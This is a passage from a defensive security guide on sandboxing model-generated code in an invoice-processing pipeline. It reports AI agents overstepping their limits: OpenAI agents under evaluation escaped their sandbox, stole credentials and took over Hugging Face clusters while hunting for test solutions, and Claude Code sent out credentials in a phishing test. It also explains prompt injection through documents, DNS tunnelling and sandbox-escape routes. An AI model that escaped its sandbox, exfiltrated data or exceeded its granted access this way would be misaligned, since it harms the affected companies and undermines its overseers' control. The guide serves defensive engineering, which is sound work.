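The alerts from these checks may be more useful than the refusals to run code. An invoice script doesn't need to start another program or open a network connection, so an attempt to do either is worth investigating. The company can set the invoice aside and examine others from the same sender. However, an attacker who has tested the attack privately may never trigger an alert, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that the pipeline is safe.

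A company that runs generated code could use the checks in this order.

| Order | Check | Which programs | What to do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax-tree allowlist | All of them | Raise an alert and send the document to a person or to a model that returns schema-bound values |
| 2 | Scanner for common coding flaws | Programs that will run on more than one document | Correct the program and repeat both checks |
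| 3 | Second model | Programs that the company plans to reuse | Have a person look at the part it flagged |
| 4 | Human review | Each reusable program once, and any run with an effect that the company can't undo | Don't run the program |

A separate banned-word filter adds little once the syntax-tree check is in place. A restricted interpreter can be useful inside a sandbox, mainly to limit the number of operations, but it can't replace the sandbox. If the company has a sandbox, the second model is the easiest of the four checks to drop.

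The checks should examine the exact file that the worker will run, using the same versions of Python and its libraries. The worker should not run anything if a checker crashes. For code that passes, Hair advises assuming that an attacker can execute any code inside the sandbox, and designing the sandbox accordingly.

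## Isolating the code while it runs

A sandbox limits the damage when a malicious program gets past every check. It applies the same restrictions whether the program is malicious, carelessly written or correct.

Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on this problem into sandboxes and other limits on what its agents can reach. Its users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled test in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from a genuine user, checking who was asking wouldn't have helped, but limiting file access and outbound traffic would have.

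### Six ways to separate code from the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files and network connections. Programs get this access by making system calls. The main forms of isolation differ in how much of the host's kernel the code can reach.

| Option | What separates the code from the host | What the two still share | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
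| Same process | Checks in the interpreter or a library | The application's memory, files, credentials and network access | Almost none at start-up |
| Separate restricted process | Operating-system rules about files, system calls and network access | The host's kernel, and any file or local service that the rules leave open | Starting one process |
| Container | The kernel gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel | Setting up the container, with no second kernel to start |
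| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A program that acts as a kernel and answers the code's system calls | The host's kernel, which the code reaches only indirectly | Extra work on system calls, so programs that open many files slow down most |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor's virtualisation features, and a separate kernel for the code | The hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any folder the company connects | Starting a kernel and reserving memory for it |
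| WebAssembly | A runtime that executes a restricted instruction format and offers only the functions the developer passes in | The process that contains the runtime | A light start, but Python and its libraries need special versions |

Hugging Face's restricted Python interpreter and vm2, a library that gives JavaScript code an imitation of its normal environment, both belong in the first row. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes an escape that worked on a configuration from vm2's own instructions, because the restricted code could load modules with the application's full rights. The maintainer quickly blocked the reported attack, but GitLab still advises against using vm2 for untrusted code because researchers keep finding escapes. It recommends containers or separate processes instead.

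Claude Code restricts a separate process with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, according to Willison (2026). How well these tools protect a system depends on the rules they are given. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports an escape from Google's coding tool Antigravity, whose Seatbelt rules allowed everything they did not explicitly forbid. Lists of banned words in code fail for the same reason.

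Companies that run strangers' code as a business tend not to rely on containers alone. Vercel, a cloud provider, runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, or microVM. Vercel (2026) treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that the code has full control of everything inside it. In August 2026, the company offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out of the microVM, and excluded escapes that only got from the container into the microVM. Before the contest, its chief technology officer had used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the microVM's kernel and wrote a tool to search for flaws. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the boundary is sound, but it does show that companies should expect attackers to automate such attacks.

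WebAssembly is the most restrictive option in practice. Docker, which sells a microVM product, objects in *Why MicroVMs* that an agent in WebAssembly can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. This objection concerns coding agents that need a complete development environment. An invoice script needs neither ability, so a company whose libraries work in WebAssembly could benefit from the restriction.

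A microVM is the best default for code that a stranger may have influenced. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for the Claude.ai website, is a reasonable alternative on cloud machines that can't start their own virtual machines. An ordinary container is suitable for frozen, reviewed programs if the host holds nothing valuable, but if the review missed a flaw, the kernel is the only remaining barrier between an attacker and the host.

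Start-up time depends on the machine and on the libraries the environment loads, so the company should measure it on its own setup. It is unlikely to be the deciding factor for 10,000 invoices a day, which arrive every 8.6 seconds on average. If each environment took two seconds to start, start-up would use about 5.6 hours of machine time a day. The worker can also start the environment while the model is still writing the program.

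### A kernel flaw in Claude Cowork

In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI showed the danger of letting hostile code share a kernel with something more privileged. They targeted Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the code gain full control of that machine. The code could then read login keys and cloud credentials on the user's Mac.

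Inside the virtual machine, the agent's code had limited rights, but it ran on the same kernel as a helper program with full rights. SOCRadar, a security company, explains that the kernel flaw let the agent's code alter data that the helper later executed. The restrictions on the agent's code were still in place, but the kernel failed to enforce them.

If a company runs generated code in a container directly on a Linux host, a flaw of this kind can give the code control of the host and every other container on it. Cowork had a second kernel to prevent this, and the Mac's kernel stayed intact. The attack still succeeded because Anthropic had given the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's files. Once the code controlled the virtual machine, it could reach any file the logged-in user could open.

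The attack required a vulnerable kernel, Cowork's local mode and the writable connection, and SOCRadar found no confirmed use of it against real users. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem by late July. The shared files are the part of this setup that the invoice company has most reason to avoid. A virtual machine with the whole invoice archive attached protects the host's kernel but exposes the data an attacker wants. The worker should pass in a copy of one invoice and connect no folders from the host.

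### Network access

Even strong isolation from the host does not stop code from sending out data it can already read. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a post for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) points out that a hostile program with open network access can upload the data, scan the company's internal network or attack someone else's server without escaping its microVM.

Code can leak data through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. Before a program contacts a server by name, it requests the numeric address from a DNS resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the request to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker can register a domain and run that server. If the code looks up a name in that domain that contains stolen data, the attacker receives the data, even if a firewall blocks every connection that would normally follow. Each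 part of the name holds only a few dozen characters, but that is plenty for a bank account number. The attacker's server can also send instructions back in its answers.

#### The AgentCore case

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service that runs code for AI agents. For example, an application can have a model write Python to analyse a table, then send that code to the service to run. Each interpreter runs in a Firecracker microVM. BeyondTrust (2026), the security company that found the weakness, praised this use of microVMs.

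Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access. VPC mode connects it to a private network the customer configures. AWS originally advertised Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

In September 2025, BeyondTrust's researchers ran a command in Sandbox mode that tried to contact a server they were monitoring. The connection appeared to fail, but the lookup for the server's name got through. They reported this to AWS, which asked for a fuller demonstration. The researchers then built a two-way channel out of lookups and answers. They could use it to send commands to the interpreter and read the results, even though the interpreter was still set to have no network access.

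They got their program into the interpreter through a CSV file, a table stored as plain text. Like the hostile invoice in white type, the file contained instructions that a model could follow while writing the Python code.

The interpreter's role determined what the researchers could take. A role is a set of AWS permissions, and the one in their test account could read files in S3, Amazon's storage service. They copied out invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures through lookups. If the role had had no access to storage, they could have taken only the data already inside the interpreter. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account, so a developer who followed the standard setup would have exposed far more than one table. (The next section covers how to choose narrower permissions.)

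AWS reproduced the problem within three days of the first report. It deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, withdrew it by 17 November, and told the researchers on 23 December that it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected" because code in Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach S3. It recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. In its documentation, AWS now promises only "limited external network access".

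AWS's reply explains why some lookups had to work, but code that uses S3 doesn't need to look up every name on the internet. AWS's later fix supports this objection. On 15 April 2026, a month after the publicity, the company closed the channel, and the interpreter can now look up only S3 addresses. Accounts from March, such as The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), therefore describe a weakness that no longer exists in that form. But for more than six months after the first report, the interpreters of customers who trusted the name "Sandbox" had a route out, and most of those customers had no reason to look for one.

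#### What an allowed destination can do

Closing the lookups didn't fully isolate Sandbox mode. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes how code in the interpreter can still read from and write to S3 buckets that belong to other organisations, including an attacker's. This works even if the interpreter has no role, because the attacker grants the access. AWS documents S3 access as a feature and can't know which buckets each customer needs, so a general restriction might break legitimate applications. The remedy is VPC mode with a policy that names the permitted buckets. AWS also offers an automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which flags any custom interpreter in Sandbox or Public mode.

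Customers who switch on VPC mode also have to filter both DNS lookups and network connections. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gębala tested VPC mode on 26 April 2026 and found that lookups could still carry data out unless the customer also set up a DNS firewall, which filters the names that code may look up. A DNS firewall doesn't stop code that already knows a server's numeric address, because that code doesn't need a lookup. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, lists this as a remaining weakness.

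Other vendors' settings need the same care. Vercel's sandbox allows unrestricted internet access by default, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. Its strictest policy blocks everything, including DNS lookups. A policy between these two can allow certain IP address ranges, but if it lists no domains, code can look up any domain name and leak data through the lookups. E2B, another sandbox provider, leaves a public DNS resolver reachable by default. Customers can block it without losing access to approved websites, because E2B can connect to those sites on the code's behalf.

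Permitting only named domains is narrower, but a program can sometimes get around the restriction. Vercel's firewall normally reads the domain name that a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection. The program can state an approved name there and a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting infrastructure and the provider accepts the mismatch, the request can reach an unapproved site. Vercel offers settings that decrypt and correct such requests, and advises customers to approve hosts that serve a single purpose.

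In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a way around Vercel's restrictions that used an approved server as a go-between (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Servers sometimes contact another address while they check a digital certificate. To demonstrate the attack, AIR's researchers made a certificate that caused an approved server to send a request containing data from the sandbox to a server they controlled. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its firewall detected no violation.

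AIR's co-founder said that Vercel needed time to work out a patch. The company had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule it out. Vercel didn't immediately comment to Smalley, so the public account comes from the people who found the flaw. More generally, any allowed service that makes its own requests can give the code in the sandbox the same network access that the service has.

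The software that enforces the boundary can also have flaws. Docker's sandbox product keeps API keys outside the microVM, and a proxy on the host adds them to approved requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that changes to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send keys to destinations the developer hadn't approved. Docker released a patch on 30 November 2026.

The invoice worker can avoid almost all of this because its generated code doesn't need a network. The developers can install the libraries in advance. If the code needs today's exchange rates, trusted software outside the sandbox can download them and supply them as a file. The model also runs outside the sandbox, so even an agent that revises its program several times can keep the sandbox offline. The worker passes each version into the sandbox and returns the result to the model.

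### Files that trusted software later runs

Data that leaves a sandbox can cause harm if other software uses it without checking it. Cohen and his colleagues at Pillar Security spent several months looking for ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file, so the agent didn't need to break the sandbox itself.

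In Cursor, for example, the agent could change the Python interpreter stored in a project's folder. An editor extension running outside the sandbox looked for Python interpreters and ran the altered one to examine it. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically. Developers have used such files for years to set how their tools build and test a project, assuming that a person wrote them.

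Two of the other findings involved permissions that looked harmless. Codex let its agent use a Git command without approval because the command normally only displays information, but with certain arguments it could do much more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI also let their agents contact Docker's background service on the host. This service starts containers and has extensive rights, so an agent could use it to do things the agent wasn't allowed to do itself. Docker's sandboxes avoid this by giving each microVM a separate copy of the service. But Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that some locally installed tool servers, which give an agent extra abilities, still run on the host.

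Cohen and colleagues list five of their seven findings as fixed. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid but gave them a lower priority because an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a hostile project. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, so it benefits if the problem seems large, but the published advisories and patches make the individual findings credible.

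An invoice pipeline has some of these tools, though fewer than a programmer's laptop. If the code in the sandbox can leave files in a folder, a developer investigating a failed invoice might open that folder in a code editor. This would recreate the situation Pillar described, on a machine with far more access than the worker. A clerk might open an exported table in a spreadsheet program that treats certain cells as formulas. A search tool might unpack any archive it finds to index the contents.

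The worker copies only the five invoice fields out of the sandbox, as text, and deletes everything else with the sandbox. This is simpler than scanning the folder for dangerous files, which would be another denylist. If developers need the other files to investigate a fault, they should open them in another isolated environment that also has no network access.

### State kept between documents

If several invoices pass through the same environment, a malicious one can affect legitimate ones that come after it. The code might replace a library, change a setting or leave a program running in the background. It might also read invoices that earlier runs left in a temporary folder. None of this requires the code to escape the environment.

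The more documents share an environment, the more records a hostile document can affect. If the invoice company starts a new environment for every 100 invoices, its ten hostile invoices could fall into ten different batches, which together contain 1,000 invoices, a tenth of the day's total. With a new environment for each document, a hostile invoice affects only its own record.

After each run, the worker should discard the whole environment and start another from a fixed image, a saved copy of the system with the required libraries. Deleting files between runs is a poor substitute, because the company would have to know every place where code can leave something behind. The image needs protection too. Rapid7 (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Cowork didn't check whether anyone had altered its virtual machine's disk image. An attacker who could already run code on the Mac could change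 the image once, and every later session would start from the altered version. The company should keep its image where the sandbox can't write, and verify the image's cryptographic fingerprint before using it.

Extra libraries in the image also add risk. An invoice script might need five or ten, but BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party packages in AWS's interpreter. It pointed out that a compromised package could open a connection as soon as a program loaded it.

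Starting a fresh environment for every document is slow for very large archives. At two seconds each, a million documents would need about 556 hours of start-up time. If the program has been reviewed and no longer changes, the company could group documents by supplier and start one environment per supplier. A hostile supplier could then interfere only with its own invoices, although somebody who forges a supplier's address could get a document into that supplier's batch. For code that nobody has reviewed, one environment per document is worth the extra time.

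### A specification for the invoice worker

The worker needs to be split into a trusted part and a sandbox. The trusted part contains only code the developers wrote. It fetches each invoice, calls the model, starts the sandbox and stores the record. The sandbox runs the generated program and holds no credentials.

The PDF parser gets a sandbox of its own. The order of work for one invoice is as follows.

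1. The trusted part copies the PDF into a fresh sandbox, which converts it to text and returns the text.
2. The trusted part sends the text to the model and receives a program.
3. After the checks on the code, a second fresh sandbox receives the program and the invoice.
4. The program writes one record, and the trusted part reads it, checks it and destroys the sandbox.

The figures in the next table are starting points. The company should run a few thousand ordinary invoices, record the most time and memory any of them needs, and set the limits at several times those values.

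| Setting | For the invoice worker | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | One new microVM per document, from a verified image | Damage to the host and to later invoices | A flaw in the microVM software or the hardware |
| Input | A copy of one invoice and one program, both read-only | Access to other suppliers' invoices | Misuse of the invoice itself |
| Network | No connection of any kind, including name lookups and the cloud provider's internal addresses | Direct leaks, outside instructions and attacks on other machines | Leaks through the record |
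| Time | 30 seconds, after which the host stops the microVM | Endless loops and slow regular expressions | Many invoices that each use the full 30 seconds |
| Memory, disk and processes | 512 MB of memory, 50 MB of disk and 20 processes | One invoice exhausting the host | A legitimate but unusually large invoice failing |
| Output | One JSON record of at most 4 KB, with the five schema fields and a maximum length for each | Smuggled files, oversized results and unexpected fields | False values that fit the schema |

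A rule that blocks only "the internet" may leave the cloud provider's internal addresses reachable, so these are worth checking separately. Many cloud machines have a metadata service, a local address from which programs can request the machine's credentials. BeyondTrust mentions earlier research in which Sonrai Security obtained credentials from AgentCore through such a service.

The host has to enforce the limits from outside the microVM, because hostile code may control everything inside it. The trusted part should stop reading after 4 KB instead of loading the whole output and then checking its size. It should parse the record as plain JSON, reject any field that isn't in the schema, and pass the values to the database as parameters. It should never run, unpack or import anything from the sandbox. Error reports should contain only a line number and an error type from a fixed list, because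 a hostile program can write its own messages.

With these settings, an attacker who fully controls the generated program can falsify the record of their own invoice and waste 30 seconds of computing time. The program can't leak another supplier's bank details through the record, because it never receives them. Ten hostile invoices a day would waste at most five minutes. An attacker who sent 10,000 could use up more than 83 hours of machine time, so the company also needs to limit how many invoices it processes at once for each sender.

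The only change the first sandbox needs is a larger output limit. It returns the text of a whole invoice, so 4 KB may be too small, and the trusted part should allow perhaps 200 KB of plain text. That text can still contain instructions to the model, and a sender who compromised the parser could make it return any text. The sender would gain little from this, because they could have written the same text on the invoice.

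Some work doesn't fit this specification. For example, matching a credit note with earlier charges requires other records. The trusted part can look up that supplier's charges and add them to the sandbox as a read-only file. This exposes one supplier's history to the code but keeps the database credential outside the sandbox. An agent that has to decide what to look up needs more than a file, so its safety depends on the tools and permissions it receives.

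## Limiting the credentials and tools the code can use

An agent that matches credit notes with earlier charges has to look up other records. Developers usually control such an agent with a list of permitted tools, each with its own narrow rules. The list stops protecting the company once one of the tools runs arbitrary code, because that code can do anything its process has permission to do, including what the other tools' rules forbid.

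Suppose the invoice company's agent has four tools, all running in the worker. `read_invoice` opens only the current invoice, `look_up_charges` returns one supplier's earlier charges, and `store_record` adds one record to the database. `run_python` runs a program, so the agent can straighten a scan or work out a total. The developers restricted `look_up_charges` by adding the supplier's number to every query. But the database credential it uses works for every supplier, and a program started with `run_python` can read that credential from the worker's settings and query the database directly, bypassing the restriction.

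Removing `look_up_charges` from the list wouldn't help either, as long as the credential stays in the worker. The misuse can also be hard to recognise afterwards. Elastic, which sells security software, points out that an attacker's code runs with the worker's identity, so its commands may look like a legitimate service account's normal activity.

Someone reviewing a tool list should look first for any tool that can run code, and find out which process the code runs in. A tool's name may not show that it can run code. For example, a "query" tool may accept any database command, and a tool that saves files may be able to write to a folder from which the worker loads scripts.

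### Programs that call tools

When an agent makes a single tool call, the model produces the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software receives the whole request before anything runs. If the agent requests the charges of supplier 4711, the software can check that the current invoice came from that supplier and refuse the call if it didn't. The model then receives the result and chooses the next call.

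In the other design, the model writes a program that makes many calls. Anthropic argued for this design in a November 2025 post about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Willison (2025) discussed the post in *Code execution with MCP*. Without this design, an agent connected to thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reads the user's request. Each result also passes through the model, so copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another could add 50,000 tokens.

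When an agent calls tools through a program, it opens only the tool descriptions it needs, and the program passes results directly from one tool to the next. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, which lowers the cost from about 38 cents to half a cent at $2.50 per million tokens. The program can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model only five rows.

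AIMultiple compared the two designs and measured a smaller saving, with the agent that wrote code using 78.5% fewer input tokens. It produced 2.2 times as many output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens, but they were a small part of the total. The invoice worker has only four tools with short results, so it would save much less. An agent that answers analysts' questions about the whole archive might save a lot.

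Anthropic also says the design protects privacy, because results stay in the environment where the program runs unless the program prints or returns them. An agent could import customers' contact details without the model receiving them. Keeping data from the model should also reduce prompt injection, but a hostile program can still misuse the real data it handles, even if the model never sees it. Anthropic warns that running agent-written code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which add overhead and security problems that direct tool calls avoid.

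#### Where to check permissions

Reading the program isn't enough to check every argument, because many don't exist until it runs. For example, a loop might take each supplier number from the result of an earlier call. CaMeL's interpreter can check each call as the program reaches it, but only because the program can't bypass the interpreter. Ordinary Python code has many ways to bypass a check that runs in the same process.

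The company therefore has to enforce permissions outside the sandbox, where each call arrives. The program's version of `look_up_charges` should only send a request to the trusted part of the worker, which holds the database credential, checks whether the request is allowed, and returns the result. This opens the sandbox's only channel to the outside, so the trusted part must treat every request as hostile input.

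The tool should identify the invoice by which sandbox sent the request, because a program allowed to name the supplier could name any supplier. The invoice's text can't reliably identify the supplier either, since a sender can print another supplier's name on it. The tool should instead use something harder to forge, such as the account that uploaded the file.

The trusted part should limit the number of calls, perhaps to 20 per invoice, as well as check each one. Without that limit, if a lookup takes five milliseconds, a program with a 30-second time limit can make 6,000. The trusted part also needs rules about combinations of calls, since a program that may read charges and send email can leak the charges with two permitted calls. The simplest rule for the invoice worker is to offer no tool that sends anything.

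Several vendors now keep credentials away from agents by adding them to requests in transit. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a vault that holds a user's access tokens and supplies the right one to each tool connection. This stops a program from copying a credential and using it later from another machine. But while the program runs, it can still make any request the connection accepts, so adding credentials without checking the requests solves only part of the problem.

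Anthropic's suggestion that agents save working code as functions for later tasks is a poor fit for documents from strangers. In the invoice pipeline, an attacker could use one invoice to plant code that runs on other suppliers' invoices. The company should review a saved function before the worker runs it again, as it would any other reusable program.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation used a malicious dataset to break into a data-processing worker at Hugging Face, and from there reached several of the company's internal clusters. The breach did not involve model-written pipeline code. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability, and says the intrusion was an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the agents were looking for the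 test's reference solutions.

The case is still relevant to a pipeline that runs generated code because of what the agents could do once their code was running on the worker. An attacker who steers the generated code with a hostile invoice can also run code on the worker, without needing a flaw in the software that loads the file.

Hugging Face ran the worker on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Each machine is called a node, and a group of nodes managed together is called a cluster.

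#### From the worker to its secrets

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) initially reported that the dataset had exploited two ways of running code on the worker. A more detailed timeline followed on 27 July and, according to Elastic, showed that the first weakness only let the agents read files.

The worker's dataset loader had a list of permitted web addresses, which stopped the agents from using it to get credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. The agents then wrote a dataset configuration that named files on the worker itself. The loader returned these files because the list covered only remote addresses. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they included the worker's source code and its environment, which contained secrets and tokens.

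The second weakness was in a template, a piece of text with slots that software fills in. The agents put Python code where a harmless value was supposed to go, and the worker ran it.

#### From secrets to the node

According to noze, the agents also obtained credentials from the metadata service. The loader's list had blocked them from fetching from this service through the loader, but it didn't apply to code that didn't use the loader. The agents used the credentials to pose as the node and request new access tokens. On the evening of 11 July, they started a container with the node's entire file system attached, which gave them full control of the node. They went on to establish themselves on eleven nodes.

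The agents also read a store of production secrets that held 136 keys, according to Tailscale, whose software connected Hugging Face's internal machines. The cluster's secrets included a key for signing identity tokens, which let the agents make valid tokens themselves instead of stealing them.

#### From the node to other clusters

Less than three hours after taking over the node, the agents used one stolen credential to gain administrator rights in several clusters. The credential belonged to a connector the clusters shared, and somebody had put the connector's account in the administrators' group by mistake. The agents used another stolen key to get onto the company's internal network. Tailscale says they used this key to add 181 machines to the network, while noze says they reached 181 devices already on it. They also gained write access to source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised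 changes.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The total overstates the activity inside Hugging Face, because the agents spent much of the first day escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands. Fortune (2026) adds that most of the actions failed. Each failure mattered little, because the agents could quickly try something else.

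Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with solutions to security tests. The agents had also read an internal database, but network records showed no bulk copying. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings don't prove that nothing left the company. The small loss is also a poor measure of how much the agents could have taken, because they wanted test solutions. A thief with administrator rights in the same clusters would probably have looked for customer data.

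#### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected nodes. It revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. noze reports that the company blocked containers throughout the cluster from contacting the metadata service.

Fixing the two weaknesses blocks this way in. A company that runs generated code has no equivalent fix, because its pipeline exists to run that code. It depends much more on the other fixes, which reduce what an attacker gains after getting in.

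The agents were unusually capable and persistent, but several of their biggest advances relied on ordinary security mistakes. noze attributes the incident's severity to the connector's excessive rights, a signing key that the agents could read, and a network key left where code was running. A less capable attacker could exploit the same mistakes, though perhaps more slowly.

### How to list what the code can reach

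A company can look for such mistakes by listing everything the generated code can read, change or contact. The list should describe the running system, because a design document may leave out access that the platform adds by default.

1. Start a harmless test program where the generated code runs, under the same account and with the same settings, while the worker is processing an ordinary document.
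2. Go through the seven places in the table and record everything the program can open or contact. The program should record the names of secrets but not copy their values.
3. For each credential, write down everything it permits, even if the pipeline uses only a small part.
4. Follow each credential to the systems it opens, look for further credentials there, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
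5. Count the records that someone could read, change or delete at each point.

| Place | What to check | What the original invoice worker might have |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every folder the account can read or write, including temporary folders and attached drives | Earlier invoices and the worker's own scripts |
| Environment variables | All the settings that the system passes to the process when it starts | The storage key and the database credential |
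| Mounted secrets | Files that the platform places in the worker, such as identity tokens | A token for the system that manages the containers |
| Cloud metadata | Whether the metadata service answers, and what its credentials permit | The machine's own role, which may permit more than the storage key |
| Databases | Which tables the credential can read, change or delete | The records of every supplier |
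| Internal network | Which machines answer, and whether they ask for a password | The accounting system and other workers |
| Downstream readers | Which people and programs use the records, logs and files that the worker writes | Clerks, the payment system and the confirmations sent to suppliers |

Step 3 often produces the biggest surprises. Wes (2026) argues in *The Container Was Not the Prize. The Token Was* that the value of a stolen Kubernetes token depends on its identity's permissions, which aren't necessarily an administrator's. A credential's name is a poor guide to those permissions. Hugging Face's connector and AgentCore's default role both permitted far more than necessary.

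Step 4 takes the longest, and it would have exposed a route like the one the agents took. Their code started with one worker's secrets, and each credential led to a more powerful one. In the invoice worker, the storage key might also give access to a backup folder containing a settings file with the database administrator's password. An inventory that recorded only that the worker can read stored PDFs would miss this.

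The company has to ask which people and systems use the output, because a test program can't find them. Even if the worker can't make payments, hostile code can redirect money by changing the bank account in a record that the payment system uses without checking.

The company should repeat the inventory whenever it changes the worker's image, role or network. It can automate the first two steps and compare each result with the previous one.

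### Three changes to the invoice worker

The effect of a change is easiest to judge by the number of records it protects. So far, the invoice company has processed only its own invoices. Suppose the 10,000 daily invoices now come in equal numbers from 50 customers, and the company keeps each invoice for a year as one PDF and one database record. It then holds 3.65 million invoices, or 73,000 per customer.

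We also assume that hostile code controls the whole worker, either because the company runs generated code there directly or because the code has escaped its sandbox. The worker starts fresh for each invoice.

| Setup | PDFs the code can read | Database records the code can read | Records the code can change | Invoices exposed if an attacker takes over a trusted process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worker with both credentials | 3,650,000 | 3,650,000 | 3,650,000 | No separate trusted process |
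| Link to one document replaces the storage key | 1 | 3,650,000 | 3,650,000 | 3,650,000 |
| A trusted process also takes over writing to the database | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3,650,000 |
| Each customer also has a separate identity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73,000 |

#### A short-lived link to one document

Cloud storage services can issue a signed URL that permits one operation on one file until a set time. A trusted scheduler holds the storage permission and gives each worker a signed URL for its own invoice. The URL should permit only reading and expire after perhaps five minutes. The scheduler should create it when the worker starts, because an invoice may wait in a queue for more than five minutes.

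Anyone who has the link to the PDF can use it until it expires. That matters little here, because the sender of a hostile invoice already has the document. The offline sandbox receives only a copy of the PDF, so the code can get the link only if it escapes into the worker.

This change reduces the number of exposed PDFs from 3.65 million to one, but it does little on its own. The database contains the important details from the same invoices, and the worker can still read and change all of them.

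#### A separate process that writes to the database

In the second change, the worker returns its finished record to a trusted process, which checks the record against the schema and writes it to the database. The worker no longer holds any database credential. Hostile code can still put false values in the worker's own record, but it can't read or change other records.

The trusted process should use the invoice number and customer name from the scheduler's list of jobs to decide where a record belongs. If it used values supplied by the worker, hostile code could overwrite someone else's record by supplying that record's details. The trusted process's credential should let it add records and look up the bank account on file, but not read the rest of the archive or alter old records.

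With these two changes, a successful attack exposes only the invoice that carried it, which the attacker wrote. At the earlier rate of one successful attack every ten days, attacks would expose about 37 such invoices a year. With the original worker, the first successful attack could expose the whole archive.

Code that escapes to the host would do more damage. If 20 workers run on the same machine, the code can read all 20 current invoices and keep reading new ones until someone notices. Replacing the host regularly limits how long this can last.

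#### A separate identity for each customer

The first two changes move the powerful credentials into trusted processes, but those processes can have flaws too. The scheduler can still read every stored PDF, and a bug might cause it to give one customer's worker a link to another customer's invoice.

The third change gives each customer a separate cloud identity that can access only that customer's files and records. A scheduler working for one customer then can't open another customer's invoices, even if an attacker controls it or it mixes up two customer numbers. In the worst case, it could open 73,000 invoices instead of 3.65 million.

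That figure holds only if each identity has its own process. If one scheduler can use all 50 identities, an attacker who controls it can reach the whole archive. Running 50 small schedulers takes more work than running one, so a company that processes only its own invoices may decide that separate schedulers aren't worth the effort. A company that holds other businesses' data would find it hard to justify using a single scheduler.

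#### How long credentials should last

People often recommend short-lived credentials after an intrusion, and Tailscale blames long-lived ones for much of the damage at Hugging Face. It suggests a vault that issues temporary credentials or a proxy that adds credentials to requests. Tailscale sells such a proxy, so its claim that full deployment would have protected the 136 keys deserves some caution. Tailscale also concedes that many companies don't use temporary credentials because they take a lot of work to set up. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends short-lived credentials with limited scope and a separate job for each task.

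Limiting what a credential can access is probably more important than limiting how long it lasts. A five-minute key to the whole invoice archive may be enough to copy thousands of PDFs, while a link to one invoice exposes only that invoice, even if the link never expires. On their busiest day, OpenAI's agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so even a one-hour credential would have given them plenty of time. They could also request new tokens and sign their own, so the expiry of any one token hardly mattered.

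## Testing the pipeline and monitoring it in use

Limits on files, network access and credentials protect the invoice company only if they work on the machines it runs. One AWS sandbox mode was advertised as fully isolated, but code inside it could still communicate with the outside through DNS lookups. A simple test would have revealed this. The company should first test its isolation, then process test invoices with malicious instructions planted in them, and finally bring in testers who change their attacks when one fails.

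### Replacing the model with a stub

Developers can test the sandbox by replacing the model with a stub, a simple stand-in that returns a fixed program. The program tries something the sandbox should block, while the rest of the pipeline runs as usual. This way, the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have written such a program.

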